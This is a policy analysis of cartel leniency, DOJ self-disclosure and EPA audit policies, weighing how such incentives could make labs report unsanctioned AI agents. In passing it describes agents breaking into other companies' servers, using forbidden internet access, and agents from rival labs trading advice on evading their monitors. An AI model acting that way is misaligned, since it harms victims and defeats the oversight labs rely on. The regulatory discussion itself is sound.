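Leniency applications fell sharply after 2015 and have only partly recovered. The index below compounds the OECD's published annual growth rates for its sample, which excludes the United States.

| Year | Change from previous year | Applications (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 100 |
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
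| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

Authorities received 383 leniency applications in 2023, the most since 2016, according to an earlier OECD report. Applications had fallen by about a third before the pandemic. The pandemic explains part of the further drop in 2020, when authorities could not easily inspect offices and firms had less reason to fear being caught.

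Private damages suits are a popular explanation. A leniency applicant escapes the fine but not its customers' claims for compensation, a form of collateral liability. Confessing can even make the firm easier to sue. It has little reason to appeal against the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it while other members are still in court. Under the usual rule, claimants can also make any one member pay for the whole cartel's harm. If five firms each overcharged customers by €20 million, the confessor could have to pay €100 million.

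Legislators have limited this risk without removing it. In the EU, a firm with immunity normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect purchasers, which would come to about €20 million in the example. It has to compensate the remaining victims only if the other cartel members cannot pay them. EU courts also cannot order disclosure of the firm's leniency statement, although claimants may use other documents. In the United States, a successful leniency applicant can pay actual damages rather than three times that amount.

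The evidence that damages suits caused the decline is at most suggestive. Lapenta examined nine EU countries that had recently made such suits easier. Leniency applications fell in most of them afterwards, but in some the fall had started before the change, and in others applications later rose. Applications also fell in the United States, which had not recently changed its rules on damages.

Bodnar and colleagues (2021) ran a laboratory experiment on how the threat of private damages affects leniency applications. Participants played the managers of three competing firms who could agree on prices and then apply for leniency. When damages were possible, applications fell noticeably, though not by a statistically significant amount, and cartels became more stable.

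Private suits can also encourage confessions if victims sue before any authority has acted, because such suits raise the chance of detection. Lai (2021) modelled both these suits and those that follow a confession, and found that the overall effect depends on whether the law protects leniency applicants from claims that follow their own confession. For AI agents, this suggests that a lawmaker could shield labs from suits based on reports they made promptly and still let victims sue labs that stayed silent.

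Some firms may not apply for leniency because the process is too much trouble. In a 2014 survey by the French competition authority, lawyers and businesses ranked the administrative burden as the main reason not to apply. In a 2019–20 survey, only 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators called it the main reason for the decline in applications. Lapenta concludes that no single cause explains the decline, and also considers more complex cartels, successful deterrence and weaker detection by other means as possible causes.

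#### Should the first to confess be immune from damages?

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority wants the government to give the first leniency applicant full immunity from private damages. According to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026), the authority worries that the cost of lawsuits often outweighs the benefit of a lower fine. Maria Jaspers, who heads the European Commission's cartel work, rejects the idea. She argues that victims would lose compensation, and that a bigger reward for the first firm would discourage others from applying, when the Commission often needs evidence from several firms to prove a case. She also thinks the Commission's existing leniency terms and investigations give firms enough reason to confess. Asian companies have recently started applying again after stopping for several years.

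Leniency applications more than doubled between 2020 and 2023 while firms still faced damages suits, which gives Jaspers some support. But the rise started from an unusually low point, and it does not show how many more firms would have confessed with full immunity.

Immunity from damages would be harder to justify for AI labs than for cartel members. When one cartel member is immune, victims can still recover money from the others. If one lab's agent breaks into a company and the lab is immune, the victim may have nobody to sue. Lawmakers could require the lab to compensate direct victims but protect it from punitive damages, or they could set up a public fund to pay victims. US securities regulators already distribute some fines to investors through such funds. An AI fund would need another source of money when the regulator waives the lab's fine.

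### Who could play the part of the other cartel member?

A firm that secretly uses an AI agent has no co-conspirator, but other people may know about the agent. Each of them could give the firm a reason to report quickly, though usually a weaker one than a co-conspirator would.

The company that supplies the agent is the most obvious candidate to report its unsanctioned use. In the Vercel case, Context.ai could see that an employee had granted its application broad access. A law could make the supplier and the customer both responsible for an unsanctioned agent and waive the penalty only for whichever reported it first. But suppliers that reported their customers would soon lose them, and a supplier that had followed the rules would have no penalty to escape. The two companies also need to share information quickly after a breach, and they might hesitate to do so if each were trying to report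 the other.

Customers and other victims are not liable for the agent, so they don't need leniency and have no reason to race to report it. But they may expose the agent, so a firm that must report before they do has a deadline but doesn't know when it is. Public exposure took days in the Hugging Face case and months in the wiki case.

Employees are the closest equivalent to a cartel's co-conspirators. Some may have set up the agent or helped to hide it, and may want protection. Aubert and colleagues (2006) found in a theoretical study that rewarding individuals, such as a cartel firm's employees, deters collusion more efficiently. Suppose ten people know about an agent and each has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will report it. A firm can reduce that risk by telling fewer people, but this is hard when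 the agent does important work.

Rival labs could race each other to report an incident if both had taken part in it. For example, agents from two labs might use the same website to exchange advice on avoiding their monitors, and each lab could then find traces of the other's agents while examining its own. The regulator should reward the second lab to report as well as the first, because the second lab's logs might be needed to work out much of what happened. As the EU does with cartels, it could waive the first lab's penalty and offer the second a smaller discount for evidence the first did not have.

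In the known incidents, each lab has mostly acted alone. The closest parallel to cartel enforcement is that one case can lead to others, as when OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic learned from the disclosure what to look for, and staying silent became riskier, though Anthropic was not competing for immunity.

A change of ownership can also encourage disclosure. In March 2024, the US Justice Department added a safe harbor to its cartel leniency policy for companies that discover wrongdoing in a business they have acquired, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. A new owner did not choose to break the law and may welcome a chance to resolve the problem. The same could be true of a firm that buys a startup and finds unsanctioned agents on its network.

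### Leniency for a single firm

The US Justice Department also offers leniency to firms that have no accomplices. On March 10, 2026, it announced its first department-wide self-disclosure policy for corporate crime. The policy covers nearly all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, which keeps its own programme. Its main reward is a "declination", a decision not to prosecute.

A company is certain of a declination only if it discloses the misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully and corrects the problem promptly. There must also be no aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious or widespread misconduct. A company that qualifies pays no criminal penalty and does not have to accept an outside monitor, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It must still give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims, as the National Law Review explains. A company that made $5 million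 from the crime would therefore lose at least that much by confessing.

Companies that come close to meeting the conditions can get a lighter settlement. The 2026 policy reduced the discount on the fine for these "near miss" cases, according to an article on Mondaq. The policy also allows credit for some disclosures that a company first made to a different agency. That could help with AI incidents, since a lab may not know whether to call a state office, the FBI or a cybersecurity agency.

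A company generally has to come forward before the Justice Department learns of the misconduct from someone else, so it is racing whistleblowers, victims and journalists rather than accomplices. JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes an exception for some cases involving whistleblowers. The exception reduces the pressure to report first, but it also means that a company may still have a reason to cooperate after an employee has tipped off the department.

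#### Has the policy increased reporting?

There is little evidence either way. The department's Criminal Division had already made its offer firmer in May 2025 by replacing a "presumption" of declination (a decision not to prosecute) with a promise. The law firm Paul, Weiss counts five corporate declinations in 2025, more than in the previous few years. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* reports that declinations requiring companies to give up profits had stayed fairly constant for four years, while those without that requirement had increased to three across 2024 and 2025.

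These numbers are too small to reveal a trend, and they measure the department's decisions rather than companies' disclosures. Prosecutors could decline more cases because more companies came forward or because the department became more generous. The department also expanded its rewards for whistleblowers in 2025, which gave companies a separate reason to confess. A better test would compare, before and after each change, how many companies disclosed misconduct that prosecutors did not already know about.

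Companies have continued to use the policy since it became department-wide. In July 2026 a New Jersey optometry business became the first healthcare company that the Justice Department declined to charge under the new version, according to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*. In October the department told prosecutors in its new Fraud Division to follow the same rules, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

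The policy has limited reach over hidden AI agents because it can waive only criminal charges. A company that uses an agent to commit fraud could benefit from it. A lab whose agent breaks into another company's servers without being told to might have committed no crime, since many computer offences require intent. That lab would gain nothing from a declination and would still face collateral liability and any fine under state law.

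## What did environmental self-disclosure bring to light?

Environmental law is a closer precedent for hidden AI agents than cartel law. A factory that breaks a pollution rule usually has no accomplice who might confess first, and it knows far more about its own operations than any inspector. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports that Occidental Petroleum had to check 140,000 points at its Texas plants for leaks, which produced at least four million data points. Regulators cannot check that much themselves. In 1999, about half of US states said they lacked the resources even for the inspections they had promised, according to an official report cited in a draft of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008).

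Environmental self-disclosure is an imperfect precedent for AI agents because environmental permits often set numerical limits on a factory's pollution, while few laws specify what an AI agent may do.

### What the Audit Policy offers

In the 1990s, some US companies found unlawful emissions that nobody else had noticed, told the regulators, and received large fines. Industry asked for protection, and several states passed laws that kept audit findings out of court or waived penalties. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed those laws and in 1995 offered its own discount on penalties, known as the Audit Policy.

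EPA divides a fine into two parts. The "economic benefit" is what the firm gained by breaking the rule, such as the cost of equipment it should have bought. The "gravity" component is the punishment on top. Under the current version of the policy, EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a firm pays no gravity component if it meets nine conditions:

- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
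- It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
- It came forward before an inspection, a third-party complaint or a whistleblower's report, and before a regulator was about to find the violation anyway.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
- It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
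- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach a court order or settlement.
- It cooperated with EPA.

EPA waives the whole gravity component of the penalty for a firm that meets every condition. If the firm misses only the first, because someone noticed the violation by chance rather than through a systematic search, it gets 75% off that component. EPA can still collect the economic benefit the firm gained from the violation, though it may forgive a trivial amount. It generally won't recommend criminal charges against the company, but it may recommend them against individuals, and the Justice Department makes the final decision.

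The 21 days begin when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so the firm can't delay the deadline by keeping the news from its executives.

The policy is guidance, so a firm can't enforce it in court. Some companies asked EPA to turn it into a binding regulation. EPA refused, saying that the policy was working well and that guidance is easier to amend. The European cartel reform suggests that a guarantee would have attracted more disclosures.

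EPA has gradually changed how firms disclose. The 2000 revision eased the policy for companies that buy a polluting facility. A buyer's 21 days to disclose cannot start before the purchase, and earlier violations at the facility do not make the buyer a repeat offender. EPA's *Interim Approach to Applying the Audit Policy to New Owners* (2008) proposed separate terms for these buyers. EPA later required most other firms to use an online portal, eDisclosure. According to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures*, EPA expected to release disclosures on request, generally before resolving the case. A firm might therefore alert potential plaintiffs before it knows whether it will get the discount.

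EPA's website still invited disclosures under the Audit Policy in June 2026. In a December 2025 memo, the acting head of EPA's enforcement office told staff to put compliance ahead of "aggressive enforcement" (Fish and Walkley, 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). The memo also promotes voluntary audits and self-reporting, which the office calls "find and fix" (Mondaq, *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook*). The law firm ArentFox Schiff expects the policy to remain important (*How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*). But if inspections and fines become rarer, the same discount on fines will persuade fewer firms to report.

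### Mostly paperwork

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. EPA called use of its disclosure policy "widespread" and reported that 88% of the users who answered its survey would use the policy again. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, that survey was EPA's only formal evaluation of the policy and covered a small number of companies that had chosen to disclose.

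The totals included many small breaches. A 1998 EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations by the telephone company GTE at 314 facilities. GTE had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid in 511 cases, and had no plan for dealing with diesel fuel spills in the other 89. Ten more telecommunications companies soon settled 1,300 violations under the policy, again mostly failures to report.

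Pfaff and Sanchirico tested whether GTE was typical. They sorted about 3,400 violations from 137 disclosure cases between 1994 and 1999 into the categories EPA uses in its ordinary enforcement. They compared these violations with those EPA had found by its usual methods in more than 17,000 administrative cases and about 1,000 court cases. Reporting and record-keeping breaches made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of those EPA found itself.

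| | Disclosed by firms | EPA's administrative cases | EPA's court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under the law on notifying authorities about hazardous chemicals | 72% | 11% | 2% |
| Share under the Clean Water Act | 7% | 26% | 14% |
| Share under the Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11% | 21% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

A few very large disclosures exaggerate the pattern. Three of the 137 cases, including GTE's, contained 1,493 violations, or 44% of the total. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, the two largest reporting categories still accounted for more than 70% of disclosure cases.

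Disclosed violations also drew lower fines, which suggests they were less serious. The fines were lower under almost every law, and often for breaches of the same section. For example, failures to report the use of certain toxic chemicals carried an average fine of $13,103 when firms disclosed them and $19,845 in administrative cases. Fines were missing for about half of EPA's ordinary cases, but Pfaff and Sanchirico found that their conclusion held even if they treated the missing fines as zero.

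The policy uncovered roughly 290 non-paperwork violations, while EPA's usual methods uncovered nearly 14,000 over the same period. These figures don't show that self-auditing is inefficient, because nobody knows how many audits firms carried out. Some firms may have found illegal emissions, fixed them and told no one. Those fixes would also benefit the environment, but they don't appear in the data.

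### Why did firms disclose so few emissions?

A more suspicious explanation is that firms may have been gaming the policy. A company might hand over hundreds of missing forms to keep EPA from inspecting it and finding its illegal emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico raise this possibility, but their conversations with EPA staff were inconclusive. EPA's official position was that a disclosure did not change a firm's chance of inspection.

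The discount itself could produce the same pattern without any gaming. If the gravity component is a fraction *x* of the fine *F*, a firm that reports still pays the economic benefit, (1 − *x*)*F*. With *p* again as the chance of detection, the basic condition for reporting becomes

(1 − *x*)*F* < *pF*

which is the same as *p* > 1 − *x*. In GTE's case the economic benefit was $52,264 and the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98% of the fine. Reporting was worthwhile at any chance of detection above about 2%. If a factory had saved so much on pollution equipment that the economic benefit was half its fine, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Raising the whole fine would not help, because *F* is on both sides and cancels out.

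The 75% discount is much less attractive, even for paperwork violations. If GTE had discovered its battery violations by accident, it would have owed about 27% of the fine, so reporting them would have saved money only if the chance of detection was above 27%.

Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the economic benefit in only seven other disclosure cases. It was 2% of the fine or less in five of them, and about a third and two-thirds of the fine in the other two. This fits the explanation, but firms had disclosed all seven violations, so the figures do not show what share of the fine the economic benefit would have been for violations that firms kept quiet.

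Lawsuits also give firms more reason to disclose paperwork breaches than emissions. Many US environmental laws let citizens sue polluters. A firm that corrects and discloses a missing chemical notification generally can't face such a suit over it, and most other paperwork breaches also carry almost no liability to third parties. But a firm that discloses illegal emissions, such as a discharge into a river, may have to pay large sums to people it harmed.

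The policy's conditions also exclude some emissions violations. A firm gets no discount for a violation it found through legally required monitoring. EPA's examples are continuous emissions monitors and compulsory water sampling, which are obvious ways for a factory to learn that it has exceeded a limit. The exclusion for serious harm may matter less, since as of 2000 EPA had never used it to refuse a discount, but it may have deterred firms with serious violations from applying.

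Paperwork breaches are probably also common and easy to find. A clerk can find one by comparing a list of chemicals with a file of forms, while finding a leak may take a technician with testing equipment.

The comparison with EPA's own cases doesn't show how common each kind of breach was, because those cases reflect what EPA looked for. One section of the chemical law, on notifying authorities of potential risks, accounted for 58% of disclosed violations and almost none of those in EPA's cases. EPA may have thought these breaches too trivial to pursue, or its inspectors may rarely have noticed them, since a missing form is easy to overlook. A thorough inspection of randomly chosen facilities would show the true mix, but neither set of cases is a random sample.

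Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest an experiment to test whether firms game the system by using small disclosures to keep inspectors away. EPA could convince firms in some regions that disclosure would not affect their chance of inspection. If firms had been gaming the system, those in the selected regions should then make fewer small disclosures.

Without such a test, the shortage of emissions disclosures is weak evidence that firms were acting in bad faith. Honest firms facing the same discount, lawsuits and conditions would also have disclosed mostly paperwork violations. Whether or not firms acted in good faith, the policy did little to inform regulators about emissions.

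### Does enforcement prompt firms to disclose?

Recent contact with regulators seems to make disclosure more likely. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) assembled data on use of the Audit Policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently experienced one of several enforcement measures. They were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. The economic theory predicts both results.

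*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, and concluded that agencies could do relatively little to encourage self-policing. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies whose violations had come to light without the policy. Large companies were more likely than small ones to disclose, and the disclosures again tended to concern reporting.

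The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Companies with known violations have probably had more contact with inspectors than the average company, so a comparison with them could hide any effect of enforcement on disclosure. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* also studied whole companies, while Short and Toffel studied individual facilities, and a company with a hundred plants may respond to an inspection at only one of them.

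*Coerced Confessions* doesn't prove that an extra inspection causes an extra disclosure, because regulators do not choose facilities at random. A plant with many problems may attract more inspections and also have more to disclose. The finding is still consistent with the cartel evidence, in which investigations prompted confessions in related markets.

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes a later study by Short and Toffel of whether firms keep their promises to police themselves. The study found that surveillance by regulators did more than threats to make firms follow through.

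### Did disclosers behave better afterwards?

A minor disclosure could still be useful if it identified firms that were policing themselves well. EPA could then inspect those firms less and spend the time on others. EPA never promised fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a facility that had disclosed, and another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others.

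Toffel and Short studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that disclosed with others in the same industry that had not disclosed but had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The sample in their draft contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They tracked the facilities from two years before the disclosure to five years after.

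Environmental performance was harder to measure than inspections. Toffel and Short measured it by "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. Regular audits might prevent some of these accidents by catching worn equipment. The comparison could include only facilities that had to report their toxic chemicals to EPA.

| Change after disclosure, compared with similar facilities | Inspections per year | One-time releases per year |
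|---|---|---|
| All disclosing facilities | −17% | −20% |
| Facilities with clean recent records | −23% | −23% |
| Facilities with recent violations or enforcement actions | No significant change | −7% (not statistically significant) |

Annual releases fell by about 0.35, from an average of 1.7 before. The odds of having any release in a given year fell by 43%. The benefits for both inspections and releases were concentrated among facilities with no citations in the year of disclosure or the two years before it. The difference between these and other facilities was clearer for inspections (p = 0.02) than for releases (p = 0.06).

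In the final version, Toffel and Short (2011) also found that disclosing firms complied better with regulations, and concluded that the reduction in inspections was warranted. An earlier study by Stafford, which their draft cites, found that disclosers received less scrutiny over a two-year period.

These results make it less likely that gaming was widespread. If most firms had disclosed trivial violations to distract EPA from worsening pollution, accidents at their plants should not have fallen. But individual firms could still have gamed the policy, and the average 17% drop in inspections gave them a reason to. The draft's main analysis treats every disclosure alike, so it does not show whether disclosing a missing label earned a firm the same reduction in inspections as disclosing an illegal shipment of hazardous waste.

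Facilities also reported their own releases. A plant that expects fewer inspections might report its accidents less carefully, which would look like an improvement. Better auditing could make the plant's reports more complete, which would look as if its performance had worsened.

Disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A company that hires a competent environmental manager might both disclose old violations and have fewer accidents. Matching companies on past inspections can't rule this out, although disclosers and their matches had similar trends beforehand. The cause matters to anyone claiming that the discount itself reduces pollution, but an inspector can use disclosure to decide where to go next because it predicts fewer accidents whatever the cause.

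This research is in some tension with *Coerced Confessions*. Recent enforcement seems to encourage facilities to disclose, but facilities with recent citations showed no clear improvement after disclosing. A regulator that uses pressure to obtain more disclosures may therefore get them from firms whose disclosures are less useful for predicting their future conduct.

### What would a missing registry entry reveal?

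Suppose a law required companies to register their AI agents and, for late registrations, waived the gravity component of the fine, leaving only the economic benefit of the violation. The environmental record suggests that companies would mostly disclose agents they had forgotten to register. Registering an agent costs little, so a company that failed to do so would have saved little and would owe almost nothing after the waiver. If the economic benefit was $20,000 of a $1 million fine, disclosing would be cheaper on average than staying silent whenever the chance of detection was above 2%. If an agent had instead saved the company $600,000 by using customer records without the required safeguards, and that saving made up 60% of the fine, the chance of detection would have to be above 60%, before counting any lawsuits.

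A missing entry can still be serious, however. Pfaff and Sanchirico acknowledge that a reporting breach can be worse than an emission, because the unreported substance may be dangerous and local authorities need to know about it before a spill. Similarly, an unregistered agent might only summarize meeting notes, or it might have the "Allow All" access that the Vercel employee granted, and either would count as one missing entry. A late registration would be much more useful if it had to include what the agent could access, how long it had run, and whether the company had checked its logs.

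A regulator should also be careful about copying the Audit Policy's conditions. If the law required AI labs to monitor their agents, as OpenAI has asked California to do, a rule against rewarding discoveries from compulsory monitoring would exclude many of the most serious incidents and leave mostly paperwork violations. The regulator could instead waive part of the penalty for violations found through monitoring, provided the lab reported them quickly.

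The condition on independent discovery would probably have excluded the Hugging Face breach, because the victim announced it first. The rule on when discovery begins might have helped more. One OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May. If that access had been a reportable violation, a 21-day deadline that started when any employee knew of it would have expired before the July attack.

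The case for inspecting disclosers less is weaker for AI than for factories. EPA could separate facilities with clean records from the rest because it had years of inspection records. A new AI regulator would have almost none, so a lab might have no recorded violations only because nobody had inspected it.

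## Do firms audit themselves more when findings are protected?

A company may have a clean record because it has never looked for violations. An internal audit costs money, and it creates evidence that regulators, prosecutors and plaintiffs can use against the company. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have discovered on its own, according to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000). Colorado became one of many states to protect internal audits by law.

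### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argues that when a firm is liable for its employees' crimes, monitoring deters some employees but also makes the government more likely to punish the firm for the crimes that others still commit.

Suppose ten employees each run one unsanctioned AI agent, and the firm pays a fine for each agent the regulator finds. Without monitoring, the regulator finds 10% of them, so the firm pays one fine on average. Monitoring persuades four employees to stop, but its records help the regulator find 30% of the remaining six agents, so the firm pays 1.8 fines on average. Monitoring therefore adds an average of $80,000 in fines if each fine is $100,000, and $800,000 if each is $1 million. In this case, a higher fine gives the firm more reason not to monitor.

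Pfaff and Sanchirico study a firm that does not know whether it is breaking the law, and find two reasons it will investigate too little. It may find problems that would cost more to fix than the harm they do, in which case the investigation only raises its chance of a fine. It also gains less than society does from finding problems worth fixing, because a firm that hasn't looked is less likely to get caught. A rule that fines firms only for failing to make worthwhile repairs removes the first reason but not the second.

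A firm deciding whether to inventory its agents faces the same choice. Suppose it is sure that one unsanctioned agent is running on its network. The agent is equally likely to be a note-taking tool, which would cost the firm $20,000 to give up, or a coding agent, which would cost $400,000 to give up. The penalty for having run either is $1 million, even if the firm has since switched it off. An inventory costs $40,000 and raises the regulator's chance of finding the agent from 15% to 30%.

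Audit privilege would lower that chance back to 15% by keeping the inventory from the regulator. Audit immunity would waive the penalty if the firm reported the agent and switched it off.

| Firm's choice | Cost of inventory | Further cost if it finds the note-taking tool | Further cost if it finds the coding agent | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | – | – | – | $150,000 |
| Looks with no protection | $40,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $340,000 |
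| Looks with privilege only | $40,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $190,000 |
| Looks with immunity only | $40,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Looks with both | $40,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 | $125,000 |

With either privilege or immunity alone, the firm still does better by not making an inventory. Privilege removes the extra risk but gives the firm nothing in return for the cost of the inventory. Immunity helps only if the firm is willing to lose the agent it finds. With both protections, the firm makes the inventory and reports the note-taking tool, but it does not report the coding agent, because losing that agent would cost more than the expected penalty of $150,000.

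### Penalizing ignorance instead

A regulator could also fine firms more if they have not investigated, which is the solution Pfaff and Sanchirico prefer. Firms that have investigated would get the lower fine whether or not they fix or disclose what they find. In the example, a $3 million penalty for firms without an inventory would raise the expected cost of not making one to $450,000. The firm would then make the inventory even if its findings were not protected.

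A regulator rarely knows how hard a firm has looked for its own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using how a violation came to light as evidence of this. In their illustration, the regulator catches 30% of violators that have investigated themselves and 15% of those that have not. Among those caught, internal documents reveal the violation for 70% of the firms that investigated and 20% of those that did not. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when documents reveal the violation, and eight times the harm otherwise, the expected fine equals the harm for both kinds of firm. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the calculation works only with one and a third.) An AI regulator could fine a firm less for an agent it found through the firm's own inventory than for one it heard about from a victim.

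They also propose an extra fine for any problem the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. The fine would suit a case where an agent has access to customer files it doesn't need, since revoking the access takes almost no effort.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, recommend high penalties, with reductions for firms that monitor, investigate and report. A firm that does all three would still pay a substantial amount, so that it bears the full cost of the harm its business causes. They thought state audit privileges gave firms too little incentive to do any of the three.

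### What the state laws protect

Firms can already keep some findings secret under ordinary lawyer-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice in any field of law. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court said that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If an employee tells the company's lawyer that an agent copied a customer file, a plaintiff can't demand a record of the conversation but can ask the employee whether the agent copied the file. The privilege is unlikely to cover a routine inventory of agents, because a firm usually makes one to manage its systems rather than to get legal advice.

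State audit privileges go further by protecting the audit report, whether or not a lawyer took part. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counts 26 states with privilege or immunity laws. Twenty had both, four had only privilege, and two had only immunity. Eight of the 26 extended the protection beyond civil and administrative cases, for example to criminal ones. Another 17 states offered only reduced penalties, modeled on the federal Audit Policy.

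According to Guerrero and Innes, a firm typically loses the privilege if it fails to correct a violation diligently, and the privilege does not cover material that the law requires the firm to report. It also generally does not bind a federal court hearing a federal claim, so a firm with a state privilege may still have to worry about federal prosecutors. Hester (2022) proposes that federal courts recognize their own audit privilege.

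Michigan offers both protections. It made audit documents privileged in 1996. To qualify for immunity as well, a facility must first send the state a notice that identifies the site and gives the timing and general scope of the audit (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012, *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*). The notice makes it harder for a firm that learns of a violation by other means to invent an audit and escape the penalty.

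### The argument over secrecy

Supporters of these laws argue that firms won't search thoroughly if the results will be used to prosecute them. EPA accepted part of this argument in its 1986 policy on auditing. It said it would not routinely ask for audit reports because doing so could reduce both the number and the quality of audits.

But the Justice Department, like EPA, rejected both privilege and immunity, according to an article on FindLaw. EPA's *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws* warned that some state laws could hinder the pursuit of environmental crimes and the public's access to information about environmental harm. For example, a family suing a factory over polluted water might be unable to use an audit showing that managers had known about the leak. The family could still test the water but would find it harder to prove what the managers knew.

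Critics also feared that the laws would shelter deliberate polluters. ALEC's *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, a model bill for state lawmakers, denies the privilege to companies that wilfully disregard environmental law or repeatedly break it. State authorities can demand an audit report and ask a judge to decide in private whether the firm must release it. This safeguard works only if the authorities already suspect something, and the report they can't see may contain the best evidence that a violation was wilful.

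The legal scholar David Dana argued in 1996 that immunity would weaken firms' incentives to prevent and fix violations, since a firm could escape the penalty by finding the violation later. Pfaff and Sanchirico reply that the higher fines they propose for firms that don't investigate would avoid this. Dana, too, favoured higher fines for violations that outsiders detect.

### Did the laws change what firms did?

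Researchers have compared states with and without these laws, but they reached conflicting conclusions. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) used 1992–2001 data on about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large amounts of hazardous waste, and accounted for inspectors visiting some facilities more than others. With the federal Audit Policy in force, a typical facility had an estimated 18% chance of a violation in a given year, compared with 15% in a state with audit privilege and 16% in a state with both privilege and immunity.

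Guerrero and Innes examined toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003. They compared changes within the same industry and state over time, which reduces the risk of mistaking a long-standing difference between states for an effect of the law. Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, studied Clean Air Act compliance at facilities owned by large public companies.

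| Study | Outcome | Effect of privilege | Effect of immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford | Chance of a hazardous-waste violation | Down 3 percentage points | Up 1 percentage point |
| Guerrero and Innes | Toxic emissions | Down 8–16% | Up 5–12% |
| Khanna and Widyawati | Clean Air Act compliance | Worse | No significant effect |

None of the three found that immunity helped, which somewhat supports Dana's concern. They disagree about privilege. In the inventory example, privilege has two opposing effects that could explain the disagreement. It makes looking for problems cheaper, so a firm may find and fix more of them, but it also halves the expected cost of finding a problem and leaving it alone.

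How the studies measured outcomes could also explain some of the difference. Stafford counts violations that inspectors detected, and a privilege that keeps audit reports from inspectors could lead them to miss some. Guerrero and Innes point out that Stafford's measure treats a missing record and a dangerous leak alike. Their own emissions data avoid this problem, but the firms reported those emissions themselves. Evans and colleagues cite research that found irregularities in the same federal database.

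Only Khanna and Widyawati measured whether firms audited themselves, and they found that neither kind of law had a statistically significant effect on auditing. The other two studies attribute the benefits of privilege to extra auditing that they did not measure. In Khanna and Widyawati's data, past inspections and the threat of liability for contaminated sites did make audits more likely. So the best direct evidence suggests that firms audit because they fear someone else will find the problem, and that protecting the findings adds little.

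Take-up in Michigan was low. Of 2,811 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, 111, or 4%, filed a notice of an audit between 1998 and 2003. Others may have audited without telling the state, but they would have given up the chance of immunity.

### Do audits improve compliance?

Even if a law produced more audits, they might not change much. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) studied Michigan manufacturers that handled hazardous waste and found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance or on the chance of an inspection. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit, as the theory predicts for firms that expect an audit to uncover expensive problems.

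Khanna and Widyawati, by contrast, found better compliance among facilities that audited. They measured compliance at the time of the audit rather than years later. They knew only whether the parent company had an audit programme, so they had to assume that the programme covered all of the company's facilities or none.

That assumption can matter. *Standardization and the Impacts of Voluntary Program Participation* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2015) recorded audits at individual facilities and tested their effect on compliance. Auditing appeared to improve compliance, but the effect was no longer significant once the analysis included the characteristics of the parent firm. Some firms may simply be better at both auditing and complying. In the Michigan data, treating a company as if it audited all of its facilities whenever it audited one would have misclassified about a tenth of the facilities.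 An AI company's statement that it audits its agents could similarly mislead if the audit covered its customer-service agents but not those that train new models.

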